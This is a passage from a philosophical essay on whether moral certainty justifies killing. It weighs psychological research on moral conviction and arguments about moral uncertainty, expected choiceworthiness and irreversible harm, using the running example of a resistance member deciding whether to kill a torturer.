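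*The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, a 2021 review by Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, reports that across 21 issues and more than 4,600 responses, people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to see their position as an objective fact (a correlation of 0.50) and as true in all times and places (0.44). They were also less willing to follow a majority, even in public. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* compares such beliefs, as their holders see them, to 2 + 2 = 4. But people with opposite views felt this way, so the feeling cannot be a good sign that a belief is true.

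Skitka and Houston (2001) report the experiment closest to this subject in *When Due Process Is of No Consequence*. They gave 123 students what the students took to be a real newspaper story about the murder of a young married couple. Some read that the suspect had bragged to friends about the murders, some that another man had bragged about them, and the rest that people who knew the case disagreed about the suspect's guilt. In half of the stories, a court convicted the suspect after a proper trial and he was executed. In the other half, the murdered husband's father shot the suspect outside the courthouse before the trial began.

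When the suspect's guilt was unclear, the students rated his death as fairer after a trial (0.35 on a scale from −4 to +4) than after the shooting (−1.29). When the students thought they knew whether he was guilty, Skitka and Houston found no significant difference between the two deaths. The students thought his death was fair if he was guilty and unfair if he was innocent, however he died.

This result is weaker than it sounds because each version of the story had only about twenty students, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. The students still rated the trial as a fairer procedure than the shooting (0.30 versus −0.23), but the trial did not noticeably change their view of whether the man got what he deserved. An earlier experiment in the same paper, with 136 students, found something similar with a milder abuse, a detective who lied to get a search warrant.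 Whether the verdict matched the suspect's guilt explained 41% of the variation in how fair the students thought the outcome was, while the procedure explained 3%.

The story also all but told the students who was guilty, an advantage people lack in real cases. Courts hold trials because they are not told the answer in advance. Someone who feels equally sure without having been told may stop caring about the procedure that could show he is wrong.

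Later work outside the laboratory suggests the same thing. After the US Supreme Court let states decide whether doctors may help patients die, the strength of people's convictions about the issue was a better predictor of whether they accepted the ruling than their earlier opinion of the Court. Researchers found the same pattern after the ruling on same-sex marriage. In *Moral Convictions Often Override Concerns*, Skitka and Mullen (2008) defended their statistics in a dispute about this kind of study. They granted that people's earlier views of a procedure sometimes predict how fair they later think it was, but argued that those views have little or no effect on how people judge the decision itself.

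Moral conviction may also distort beliefs about facts. Cao (2026), in *The Role of Moral Conviction in Neural, Attentional, and Metacognitive Processes*, asked 140 American adults 200 factual questions with two possible answers and had them rate their confidence in each answer. Half the questions were about issues that people tend to moralise, such as the death penalty, and half about matters such as whether to binge-watch a television series. For every issue, the true answers favoured each side equally often.

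When the true answer suited people's existing view, their odds of answering correctly were 1.62 times as high, which would raise an even chance to about 62%. Stronger moral conviction made people more confident but not more accurate, and slightly less accurate when the true answer went against their view. Confidence was least reliable as a sign of accuracy when the facts conflicted with a strongly moralised belief. Cao did not register the analysis in advance, so other researchers should repeat the study before anyone relies on the exact figures.

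In her calculation, Marta was 0.95 sure that the officer is the torturer and treated this as separate from her moral judgement. But if her hatred of torturers makes her too confident about who they are, her figures for both are too high for the same reason.

People differ in how readily they recognise that their beliefs may be wrong. Psychologists call this readiness intellectual humility. It is easier to test a related ability, which is being more confident when right than when wrong. Cao cites Rollwage and colleagues (2018), who found that people with more radical political beliefs were worse at this, even when they only had to judge which of two pictures contained more dots.

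However, some evidence suggests that people hesitate when they see that they may be wronging someone. In *Confidence in moral decision-making*, people became less confident in their choices when they did more harm to an innocent person for their own gain. Such hesitation gives little protection to a victim whom the killer does not regard as innocent.

### What surveys of support for violence leave out

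Psychologists often link moral conviction to violence. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025), a review of research in several fields, concludes that it can lead people to vigilantism as well as to good causes. Skitka and colleagues also report that convictions predict voting and activism equally well on the left and the right, in 21 datasets covering about 39,000 cases. A strong conviction makes people more likely to act, whether or not it is true.

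Few people say they support political violence in general. In the American survey behind *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, fewer than 4% of people of any party affiliation thought it was usually or always justified. According to UC Davis Health's *Survey shows little shift in Americans’ views on political violence* (2026), a survey of more than 8,000 adults found that support for political violence and willingness to take part in it changed little between mid-2024 and mid-2025, though the share who thought it justified in at least some circumstances rose slightly.

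The factors associated with support for political violence give little reassurance that this support is well founded. *Who Supports Political Violence* found that feeling like a victim was one of the strongest predictors, whether or not the person had actually been wronged. Publicity may matter too. Dolan (2026), in *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*, describes a study suggesting that Democrats became more supportive of violence against Republicans after police arrested Mangione over the killing of a health insurance executive, even though the arrest provided no new argument that such violence is just.

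Moral conviction is only part of the explanation for support for violence, because not all supporters see themselves as righteous. *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism* (2026) reports an experiment with 179 supporters of Black Lives Matter, in which those who took on the role of a villain became more supportive of political violence. In another of the paper's studies, environmentalists who identified with villains tended to think of villains as justified.

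All of these studies measured what people say. Four per cent of American adults would be about ten million people, and only a tiny fraction of them ever attack anyone for political reasons. Some people may hide their willingness to use violence, as PsyPost's *MAGA Republicans are more likely to justify political violence, study finds* points out, while others may call violence "usually justified" but never be willing to commit it.

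There is less evidence about acts. In *Moral spillovers*, Mullen and Nadler had people read about a legal decision, then gave them a pen to fill in a questionnaire. More people stole the pen when the decision went against their moral convictions. This was real misconduct, but far less serious than killing. Across the 58 countries in *The psychology of offensive and defensive intergroup violence* (2026), willingness to attack other groups was higher where there was more political terror and internal conflict, but willingness to defend one's own group was not. This connects attitudes with real violence, but it does not show that the people who expressed those attitudes committed the violence.

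The psychological studies also cannot show that a conviction is false. People who hid Jews from the Nazis presumably felt the same kind of certainty, ignored the majority and the law, and were right. Marta can learn from these studies that her feeling of certainty is poor evidence for her conviction, and that she may be bad at noticing better evidence against it.

### Is the wrongness of killing open to the same doubt?

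If doubt about moral convictions should make Marta distrust her belief that she may kill, perhaps it should also make her distrust the belief that killing is wrong. People hold that belief with great conviction too, and regard it as an objective fact.

In *If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is*, Pleasants (2015) argues that the wrongness of killing is not open to doubt in this way. He draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought some things are so basic to how people live that it makes no sense to prove or question them. In ordinary circumstances, a person who says "I cannot be sure that this is my hand" sounds confused or ill rather than careful. Pleasants thinks the same of someone who asks why it is wrong to kill an innocent person who threatens nobody. He calls our certainty that this is wrong "basic moral certainty." Unlike Descartes's moral certainty, it isn't a high degree of confidence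 based on evidence.

Philosophers explain why killing is wrong by saying, for example, that it deprives the victim of a valuable future or causes a "universal and irreversible disability". When Pleasants read such explanations to audiences, people usually laughed. He thinks the explanations are true but sound absurd because they are so anticlimactic compared with the gravity of killing someone.

Pleasants's critics Stefan Rummens and Robert Brice object that whole societies have burned witches, traded slaves and committed genocide, so the certainty that killing is wrong cannot be universal. Pleasants replies that every society holds that killing is wrong but allows exceptions, and that only the exceptions vary. In Nazi Germany, he argues, people went from killing disabled children at their parents' request to killing Jews in death camps, and still believed that killing is wrong. They came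 to regard whole groups as dangerous and as less than persons, and kept the rule for everybody else. Even Himmler and Eichmann reacted with horror when they watched mass killings they believed were justified.

Horror does not prove that an act is wrong, since people have also felt disgust at harmless things. Nor is a belief true just because almost nobody doubts it. The agreement of so many societies would be stronger evidence if they had reached the belief independently, as Ana did. But Pleasants thinks the belief resembles an innate disposition, and if all human beings inherited it from the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A sceptic could still doubt the belief, but he would have to doubt almost every other moral belief as well, including the belief that torturers do wrong, and Marta would then have no reason to kill the officer.

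If Pleasants is right, the belief that killing is wrong is less doubtful than the belief that a particular killing is permissible. The crusaders and inquisitors on Williams's list were mistaken about the exceptions to the rule against killing, not about the rule itself. Anyone who believes that he may kill a particular person is claiming an exception, so he is relying on the kind of belief they got wrong. Castellio's case against burning heretics fits this pattern, because he compared a plain rule against killing peaceful people with an obscure reason for breaking it.

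This is a strong argument for sparing Servetus, but a weaker one for sparing the officer. Pleasants's certainty is about innocent people who threaten nobody, whereas the officer is guilty and will torture another prisoner tomorrow. Nearly everyone accepts some exception for stopping such a man, though they disagree about who may do it and when. People have also made terrible mistakes by failing to act. Williams counts failures to help among the possible catastrophes, and these may be harder to notice because they don't require anyone to do anything.

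Even in Marta's case, killing the officer is wrong if she is not permitted to kill him, but sparing him is wrong only if she is required to kill him, and it is harder to be sure that killing is required than that it is permitted. Suppose she is 0.86 confident that she may kill him and 0.4 confident that she must. The chance of doing wrong is then 0.14 if she kills him and 0.4 if she spares him. If she takes Ana's disagreement seriously, and her confidence falls to about 0.48 that she may and 0.2 that she must, the chance of doing wrong becomes 0.52 if she kills him and 0.2 if she spares him, so killing him is now the more likely mistake.

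## Should doubt about what is right count like doubt about facts?

Adding up chances in this way treats a moral mistake like a factual one. If there were one chance in seven that Marta was aiming at the wrong man, almost everyone would tell her not to shoot. It is less obvious that she should hold back if she has the right man but there is one chance in seven that shooting him is wrong. Philosophers have argued about this for several decades, mostly with examples about eating meat and abortion, and some think moral doubt should make no difference to what a person does.

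### Don't know, don't kill

Guerrero (2007), in *Don’t Know, Don’t Kill*, argues that how carefully people must check a belief depends on what they mean to do with it, and applies this to moral beliefs as well as factual ones. In one example, Jack and Jill both want to know whether anyone is inside an abandoned house. Jack is counting the town's residents, so he can knock, shout and leave. Jill is about to demolish the house, so she should search every room, perhaps twice. If she only knocks and shouts, she may have good grounds for believing that the house is empty, but she still must not knock it down. Montaigne made much the same point about evidence of witchcraft.

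His main example is Douglas, who is thinking of killing a healthy pig for dinner. Douglas wonders whether pigs matter enough morally that killing them for food is wrong. He thinks hard about it but cannot decide. He has plenty of other food that he would enjoy and that he knows is permissible, but he likes pork, so he kills the pig.

Guerrero thinks Douglas is to blame for this, but Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman would have to disagree. They hold that people who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. Douglas isn't, because the question is difficult and he made a reasonable effort to answer it. Guerrero blames him because he knew that he didn't know the answer and went ahead anyway.

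Guerrero's principle, "Don't Know, Don't Kill", applies to someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status. She is blameworthy if she kills it or has it killed, unless she believes that "something of substantial moral significance" compels her to. Avoiding a ten-mile walk in the sun would not be substantial enough. She has to believe that the moral reasons, taken together, decisively favour killing, and not just that killing is allowed. The reasons would decisively favour it if she could save a human infant only by killing a creature whose status she did not know.

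The principle concerns blame, which Guerrero distinguishes from wrongness. If pigs turn out not to matter, Douglas has not wronged the pig, but he is still to blame, like a driver who speeds through a stop sign without looking when the road happens to be empty. Conversely, a person who has thought the matter over as carefully as the stakes require, and believes she is morally compelled to kill, may be blameless even if the killing is wrong.

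Guerrero defends the principle by imagining extraterrestrials who cannot communicate with us and are unsure whether we matter. We would not want them to kill us merely for convenience, and we would think they ought not to.

He thinks the principle condemns few abortions. Many women who have one have no doubts about the moral status of the fetus, and many others reasonably believe that something weighty compels them, such as their health or the difficulty of raising a child. He thinks a woman would be blameworthy in the unusual case where she is unsure whether the fetus has the same moral status as an infant and wants an abortion only because pregnancy is mildly inconvenient.

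Marta knows that the officer has moral status but doubts whether he has lost his right not to be killed. Guerrero's reasoning seems to apply to that doubt too, and he accepts similar principles about other acts, including one against invading a territory without knowing whether the invasion will do more harm than good. The officer's next prisoners certainly have substantial moral significance, but Marta was only 0.4 confident that she must kill him, so she does not believe that she is compelled to. She would therefore be blameworthy for killing him, while a comrade who felt sure that it was a duty could claim the exception. It is odd that the person with the fewest doubts is most easily excused under a principle of caution. Guerrero would answer that the comrade must also have reached his belief reasonably, which takes a great deal of checking before a killing.

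### Moral risk and the cost of avoiding it

Douglas had no answer to his question, whereas Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, asks about someone who has reached an answer and might be wrong. One well-known argument against abortion is that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and that abortion does this to a fetus. A woman might reject this argument because she thinks the fetus is not the same individual as the later child, or that nobody has to lend her body to keep another person alive. Moller points out that these replies depend on very difficult questions about personal identity and what we owe to strangers. Even if the woman finds the replies convincing, she should admit that there is a real chance she is mistaken.

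People can make moral mistakes even when they know all the facts. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships before he became an abolitionist. He had seen for himself how the traders treated their captives, and he learned nothing new about it before he changed his mind. He later wrote that "custom, example, and interest" had blinded him.

Moller uses the example of Frank, a medical school dean, to argue that the chance of a moral mistake should affect what people do. Frank can carry out some research in two ways, and plan A would mean slightly less paperwork than plan B. All ten members of his ethics committee think plan B is permissible, but four of them think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank has no time to study the question and no reason to distrust those four. If he chooses plan A to save some paperwork, he seems not to care enough about doing wrong,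 even though the other six members think plan A is fine.

Moller also rejects the opposite extreme, which is close to Kant's rule and on which people must avoid every moral risk however small it is and whatever it costs them. Moller thinks that moral risk gives people a reason to hold back, and that its strength depends on at least five things:

- how likely the act is to be wrong
- how wrong it would be
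- what it would cost the agent not to do it
- how far the agent is responsible for having to make the choice
- whether not doing it carries a moral risk too

He thinks the moral risk usually lies only in having an abortion, because few people believe that a woman is morally required to have one. But continuing a pregnancy can be a great burden, which can outweigh that risk. He therefore concludes that most women have a moral reason against abortion, "probably not a weak one", but that it is not always decisive. He doesn't extend this to the law, because legislators would be imposing the burden on other people. If abortion is permissible, forcing women to bear that burden would be a serious wrong.

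Other philosophers doubt that the risks are so one-sided even for an individual. Carrying a pregnancy to term is plausibly the greater moral risk in some cases, such as when the child would suffer terribly, and Moller accepts that exception. He also thinks that most controversial questions, such as euthanasia and the death penalty, involve comparable risks on both sides. If so, his argument helps Marta less than Frank, because Frank could avoid a possible catastrophe by filling in some forms, while Marta would be leaving other people to be tortured.

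Napier, in *Uncertain Bioethics*, draws a stricter conclusion about several kinds of killing in medicine. He argues that people should not act on the belief that such a killing is permissible if three things are true of it:

1. Something undermines the thinking behind the belief or makes it unstable.
2. The case for it isn't strong enough to make up for the cost of being wrong.
3. Nor is the case strong enough to answer equally able people who disagree.

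Napier explains what it means to undermine a belief by describing a visitor to a factory who sees widgets that look red. The foreman then tells him that red lamps are lighting them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer enough to justify believing that they are. Napier thinks that evidence about how culture and motives shape moral intuitions should affect our confidence in those intuitions in a similar way.

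He applies this to abortion, embryo research, euthanasia and the withdrawal of food and water from minimally conscious patients. In the last case, he notes that severely disabled people rate their own quality of life nearly as highly as other people rate theirs. Outsiders who think a patient would not want to go on living may therefore be wrong. This is a good reason for caution, and it does not depend on treating moral doubt like factual doubt, because whether the patient would want to go on living is a question of fact.

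Napier's broader argument depends on his claim that killing is the morally risky choice. Moller disagrees about euthanasia, since refusing to kill a dying infant may leave it in terrible pain for the rest of its short life. Napier considers a mistaken killing very serious because he holds that every human being has intrinsic dignity from conception, but able philosophers deny that claim about dignity. He could reply that the chance they are wrong is enough to make killing risky, but then he should also allow that refusing to kill might be cruel. He leaves open whether his argument covers every intentional killing, and he sets aside war and the death penalty.

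### Putting numbers on moral doubt

Unlike these writers, Ted Lockhart proposed a formula for weighing doubt, in a book published in 2000. In the version Guerrero quotes, people should choose the action most likely to be right. This ignores how bad each mistake would be, so Jacob Ross, Andrew Sepielli and others argued for taking that into account too. Harman compares their idea to buying fire insurance, which makes sense even for someone who believes her house won't burn down.

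In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend maximising expected choiceworthiness, the best-known rule of this kind. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral view is a number for how strong the moral reasons for it are if that view is true. For each option, a person multiplies its choiceworthiness on each view by her credence in that view and adds up the results. She then picks the option with the highest total.

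Suppose Marta is certain of the facts about the officer. She thinks there is a 90% chance that killing him is permitted, in which case it is worth 10 because it would protect his prisoners, and a 10% chance that it is a grave wrong, in which case it is worth −200. Sparing him is worth 0 on both views.

| Option | If killing is permitted (0.9) | If killing is a grave wrong (0.1) | Expected choiceworthiness |
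|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the officer | 10 | −200 | (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −200) = −11 |
| Spare the officer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She should spare him, even though she is 90% confident that she may kill him. With these numbers, the rule favors killing only if she is more than 200/210, or about 95%, confident that it is permitted. The probabilists' exception for other people's rights left open how confident a person must be, but this rule sets a threshold once someone has supplied the numbers.

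The answer changes if sparing him is also wrong. Suppose that on the view that killing is permitted, leaving the prisoners to him is worth −15. Sparing him then totals 0.9 × −15 = −13.5, which is worse than the −11 for killing him, so Marta should kill him. The table also leaves out waiting, which might be better than either option because she could learn more in the meantime.

A common alternative, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever moral view one finds most plausible. Marta would then kill the officer, even if she were only 51% confident that she may. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord, 2018) argues against this approach. My Favourite Theory lets people ignore a 49% chance of committing murder, which is hard to accept even for someone who doubts expected choiceworthiness.

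### Where the numbers come from

To show how hard it is to find the numbers, Harman describes a person who could stop a train from hitting five people by pushing one person in front of it. Utilitarians, who want the best overall consequences, say she must push, while followers of Kant say she must not. To weigh these views, she has to know whether letting five people die is as bad on the utilitarian view as killing one is on the Kantian view, and it is very hard to see how anyone could find out.

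Marta has the same problem with the −200. If the wrong were worth −80 instead, the total for killing would be 9 − 8 = 1, and she should go ahead. Whether she should kill the man would then depend on how values in one moral view compare with values in the other, and neither view includes a way to compare them.

MacAskill and colleagues accept that such comparisons are not always possible, and recommend different methods for different cases. Some moral views only rank options from best to worst, and a person can then treat the views like voters in an election. Other views also measure how much better one option is than another, but each uses its own scale. For these, they propose variance voting, which rescales each view's numbers so that all the views have the same spread, then weights each view by the person's credence in it.

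But if Marta applied variance voting to only these two options, it would give each view the same gap between killing and sparing. The more probable view would then always win, so she would kill the officer. The method could reflect how grave the wrong is only if she included a wider range of acts. The case for caution therefore depends on showing that more is at stake on one view than on the other, and nobody knows how to make that comparison.

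The opposite danger is that a view with enormous stakes will decide everything, however unlikely it is. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, describe a firefighting robot that has time to reach only one of two rooms. It can save one person on the right, or go left, where there is a 50% chance that four people are trapped. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian view, which scores going left at −1 and going right at −2. It gives 1% to a view on which it has a near-absolute duty to save the person it can see, which scores left at −10,000 and right at −1,000. Weighted by credence, the scores total −100.99 for left and −11.98 for right, so the robot goes right, even though the view it gives 99% credence favours going left.

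Fanaticism can also favour killing. A judge might give 99% credence to the view that burning a heretic is wrong, and score that wrong at −1,000. He gives the other 1% to Beza's view that sparing the heretic will lead to souls being lost for ever, which he scores at −1,000,000. Burning then has an expected value of −990 and sparing has one of −10,000, so by this calculation the judge should burn the heretic, even though he is almost certain that doing so is wrong.

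Szabo and colleagues prove that expected choiceworthiness is fanatical in the strongest sense they define. One of the rules they propose instead compares options by their median scores, weighted by credence, so that extreme scores have less influence. This would stop the judge, but it would also remove Marta's reason for caution, because a view she gives only 10% credence could not affect the median. Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can reply that decisions about facts have the same problem, since a tiny chance of a vast benefit can also outweigh everything else. That is true, but the judge still needs a reason to dismiss Beza's view that would not also let Marta dismiss her own doubts, and he can't get one from the arithmetic.

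Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, analyses such choices using suppositional desires, meaning what a person would want on the supposition that a given moral view was true. If Marta's numbers measured these desires, they would all be on one scale, because the desires would all be hers. But on this approach, someone who would hardly mind having committed a murder would have little reason to be careful.

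### Is it wrong to take a moral risk?

Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and reaches for an unmarked bottle. She is almost sure it contains syrup, but it might be arsenic. In *Running Risks Morally*, Weatherson (2014) agrees that using it would be seriously wrong. He then describes Martha, who is almost sure it is morally permissible for her to eat a steak, and Agnes, who is almost sure it is morally permissible for her to have an abortion. In his examples both are right, though neither can be certain. He thinks they may act as they please and that the mere chance of a moral mistake gives them no reason to hold back.

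He thinks Martha's situation is more like Bob's than Carla's. Bob is deciding whether to visit an art gallery on his way home. He gets nothing out of paintings and is nearly sure that appreciating them is not in itself part of a good life, though a colleague he respects disagrees. Bob walks straight home, which seems perfectly reasonable. He could have gone only because he wanted to improve his welfare, whatever welfare turns out to be, and that would be a strange motive. People normally want particular things that make their lives go well, such as friends and good health.

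On Weatherson's account, Martha has concluded that the cow's interests do not outweigh her dinner, so her only motive for turning down the steak would be a wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. The philosopher Michael Smith called this kind of motive a fetish. A good person jumps into a river because a child is drowning, and does not also need to think that rescuing children is right.

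Weatherson treats Moller's dean, Frank, in the same way. If the four committee members know something about what plan A would do to patients, Frank should listen to them, but that is a factual risk. Suppose instead that everybody knows exactly what both plans would do, and the four object only because they are Kantians who think they can answer the latest criticisms of Kant. Weatherson thinks their objection should not matter to Frank at all.

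He also argues against the simple rule that it is wrong to choose an option that might be wrong when another option certainly isn't. Suppose a woman is sure of this rule, almost sure that eating meat is permissible, and sure that eating vegetables is permissible. The rule implies that eating meat is wrong for her, so she should be certain that it is wrong. But she was almost sure that it was permissible. So anyone who accepts the rule and thinks it through can never have the kind of doubt that the rule is meant for.

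This is a good objection to the simple rule, but people can take moral doubt seriously without accepting that rule. Sepielli rejects it too, in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*. He thinks that what a person should do depends on how wrong an act might be and how strong the reasons for it are, not just on whether it might be wrong.

Sepielli's main reply is that Martha can turn down the steak for the sake of the cow. She is not certain that its suffering matters, but she thinks it might, and this can motivate her a little, just as a person might drive to a shop that she thinks may be open. Smith himself later wrote that the force of a moral judgement depends partly on how sure the person is of it, and he did not regard motives from uncertain judgements as more fetishistic than others.

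This reply seems right, especially about killing. Marta may hesitate to shoot because the officer is about to die and might not deserve to. She doesn't need an abstract wish to avoid wrongdoing. Such a wish would not be very strange, though, because she has already approved one killing that she now thinks was wrong, and so has good reason to care about getting the answer right, whatever it is.

Weatherson concedes that people can have a reason not to do something because it might be cowardly or unfair, and he came to think that Guerrero's argument may work if it is about risks of this kind. He also agrees that a person acts immorally if she believes that killing is wrong because it destroys a soul, and then kills a creature that she thinks may have one. Marta could put many of her doubts in these terms. She might wonder whether the killing would be cruel, or whether she wants it out of revenge.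 These doubts could give her a reason not to kill, even if Weatherson is right that the bare thought that an act may be wrong does not.

His other main argument is that philosophers who want a rule people can follow when they do not know which moral view is true disagree about what that rule should be. Weatherson describes a woman who divides her credence among three moral theories and has four options, one of which she rules out as horrible. Of the remaining three, one has the best chance of being permissible but the worst expected value, while another has the best expected value but the worst chance of being permissible. Lockhart would recommend one of these two and Sepielli the other, so she needs a further rule for choosing between their rules. Weatherson concludes that every theory eventually holds people to a standard that they may not accept.

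He is probably right, but that does not mean moral doubt should count for nothing. People who disagree about how much fire insurance to buy can still agree that some is sensible.

Field, in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, challenges the claim that moral and factual doubt should affect us differently, using cases that Frank Jackson made famous. In the standard version, a doctor has three drugs. One will partly cure the patient, one will cure him completely and one will kill him, but she can't tell the last two apart. She should give him the partial cure, although she knows it is not the best of the three. Field argues that the differences between moral and factual doubt in such cases are only apparent.

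In a moral version of the case, suppose Marta is evenly divided between the view that killing the officer is terribly wrong and the view that leaving him at his post is terribly wrong. She could instead kidnap him and hold him until the war ends, which she thinks is slightly wrong on either view. Kidnapping him seems the sensible choice. But if only the true moral view mattered, she would have to do whatever it required, and her uncertainty about which view is true would be no reason to compromise.

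### Would moral doubt excuse the wrong people?

Harman's objection in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* is about blame. She imagines Anne, who gives her dying husband poison that she has every reason to think is medicine. Anne is not to blame, because she did what she should have done given her beliefs. Harman argues that if moral beliefs counted in the same way, people who acted on a terrible moral view they were sure of would also be doing what they should, and so would be blameless.

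Harman's example is Max, who kills innocent people to protect the finances of his Mafia family. He is completely convinced that loyalty requires it. He has thought about morality as much as most people have, and believes that those who disagree with him have fallen for a "wimpy" morality. Harman thinks Max is obviously to blame despite his sincerity, because he knows that he is killing innocent people and does not care enough about that.

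She also describes a father who has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90% confident that he ought to keep the promise. But he has been listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong, and he is 10% persuaded. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, a rule that weighs credence against stakes will require him to break his promise. Harman thinks he would be treating his daughter badly, and that she would be right to resent it. The example is strong because it shows that hedging can harm people, since giving some weight to every moral view means giving some to the bad ones.

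Harman concludes that what people should do depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral view is actually true, a position she calls Actualism. A police officer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a cleaner is behind the targets at a shooting range must not fire, because she might kill somebody. A slaveholder who is 90% sure that he ought to beat his slaves must not beat them, because he knows that he would be beating captive people. It makes no difference whether he doubts his moral view.

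Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, argues that people who take moral doubt into account can avoid these conclusions about right and blame. One way is to separate the question of what it makes sense for a person to do given her moral views from the question of whether she is to blame for doing it, which Harman connects. Max may be acting sensibly given his moral views and still be to blame for having such cruel ones. Harman thinks this separation makes the rule uninteresting, because the rule then only describes what follows from people's views, however bad those views are.

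Another reply is that Max's own certainty should not be what counts. In his answer to Weatherson, Sepielli says that the probability of a moral view may differ from an agent's own credence in it. If so, Max cannot make a killing more acceptable by feeling sure that it is right. Harman considers a similar proposal, that people should follow only the moral beliefs they are justified in holding. She replies that Max might have learned his code from people he had good reason to trust, and that he would still be to blame.

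Guerrero would say that Max should have looked much harder, because he was going to kill people. Guerrero makes this argument about an ancient slaveholder who had never questioned slavery. Harman replies to such arguments that ethics is hard, and that some people think carefully about it and still get it badly wrong. She is right about that, and the inquisitors are an example. But if ethics is so hard, people about to kill someone have even more reason to ask whether they have got it wrong.

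Actualism is least helpful here. It explains why the inquisitor is to blame whether or not he had doubts, because he knows that he is burning a peaceful man. But Marta is trying to find out whether she is making the same kind of mistake. Harman's view implies that she should kill the officer if the true morality requires it and should not if it forbids it, which she already knew. Harman may well be right about blame, but Marta still needs a way to decide what to do.

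### People who are confident but not certain

Guerrero wrote his principle for people like Douglas, who know that they do not know. Someone who wrongly thinks she knows that a killing is just is not like Douglas. But a person who is 95% sure that trees have no moral status might also admit that she does not strictly know it, and it would be absurd to blame her for using paper. Guerrero therefore considers a looser principle that applies only to people who are "pretty uncertain", which he suggests means a confidence of less than 0.8. This version does not apply to Marta when her confidence that she may kill the officer is 0.9, but it does apply once Ana's disagreement lowers it to 0.5. For people above the threshold, Guerrero has to rely on their duty to investigate before they act.

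Moller's argument does apply to confident people, because it begins with someone who has already decided that the arguments against an act fail. Napier's applies to them too, since people who feel sure can still have poor grounds. But Moller's reason for holding back is weaker when holding back will make other people suffer, and Napier's argument covers only certain killings in medicine.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness applies to anyone who is less than completely certain, but it gives less protection the more confident the person is, whether or not that confidence is justified. Suppose Marta is 0.97 sure that she may kill the officer. With the original numbers, killing him is worth (0.97 × 10) + (0.03 × −200) = 3.7, so by this rule she should do it. But if people who feel as sure as she does about such things are right only 80% of the time, and she uses that figure instead, killing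 him is worth (0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × −200) = −32. Strong moral conviction tends to make people more confident without making them more accurate, so anyone who uses this rule to decide about a killing should first ask how often people who felt equally sure have been wrong.

Someone who is completely certain has no doubts for the rule to take into account. The inquisitor could put his credence at 1 and find that the calculation favoured the burning. Harman would still blame him, but he would not have expected the blame, and it would not have stopped him. Other people might have stopped him if he had been willing to treat their disagreement as a reason to be less sure.

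## What does it add that a harm cannot be undone?

Mill trusted fallible people to act because they can correct their mistakes, but nobody can correct a killing. The calculations about Marta so far leave this out. In them, a wrongful killing has a large negative value, but a wrong that she could put right a week later could have the same value.

### Grave, irreversible and impossible to make good

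Whether a harm can be undone is a separate question from how bad it is, though people often call a harm irreversible when they mean that it is very bad. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection. Someone whom doctors cure completely of a nearly fatal infection has suffered a grave but reversible harm.

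Money can compensate for some harms that nobody can reverse. A driver who kills a farmer's cow can't revive it, but he can pay for another and leave the farmer no worse off. If he kills the farmer's dog, paying for another won't make up for the loss. Sunstein thinks people who mourn an extinct species or a ruined wilderness feel this kind of loss, because what they lost was unique and not just expensive. He adds that unique things are not infinitely valuable, since even parents don't take every precaution to protect their children.

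Death is grave and irreversible, and nobody can compensate the person who dies. Marta's group could pay the officer's widow, but that would compensate only her. People who take dangerous jobs accept money in advance for a risk of death, but they agree to the risk, and the officer has not. Killing him also removes the person with the most reason to show that it was a mistake. Some other harms are almost as hard to compensate. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), Sunstein counts a loss as irreparable even if something can be done about it, as long as that is not enough. This would cover blinding someone, and perhaps imprisoning him for thirty years.

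Every act is irreversible in the trivial sense that nobody can change the past, but that gives people no more reason to hesitate over a killing than over a holiday. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, argue that although nobody can "untake" a decision, people can repair the effects of some decisions and not of others. A manufacturer who makes too much this month can make less next month, but a power company that drained the hot water under Yellowstone's geysers could never bring the geysers back.

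Fisher and Krutilla also remark that few people worry about the death of a single animal as long as its species can still reproduce. This makes sense in conservation, where another animal can take its place, but not for people. Killing the officer is irreversible even if the police can recruit another one, because reversing a harm to a person means undoing it, or making up for it, for that person.

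### Why a good bet may be worth delaying

The theory of irreversible choices comes from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or let loggers clear it, when nobody yet knows how valuable the forest will be. The owners can still clear it next year if they wait, but if they clear it now, they can't use anything they learn next year to save it.

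Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they do not mind taking risks.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains this with the example of a forest that may contain valuable genetic material. Preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if it contains the material and 60 if it doesn't, while clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can preserve the forest if the material is there and clear it if it isn't, but one who commits now has to make the same choice in both cases and will be wrong in one of them.

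Keeping a choice open has value because people may learn something before they make it. Economists call this quasi-option value, to distinguish it from other uses of the term "option value". An irreversible act with a positive expected value may still be a mistake, because waiting may be better. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied this to companies, which should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the information they expect to gain from it is worth.

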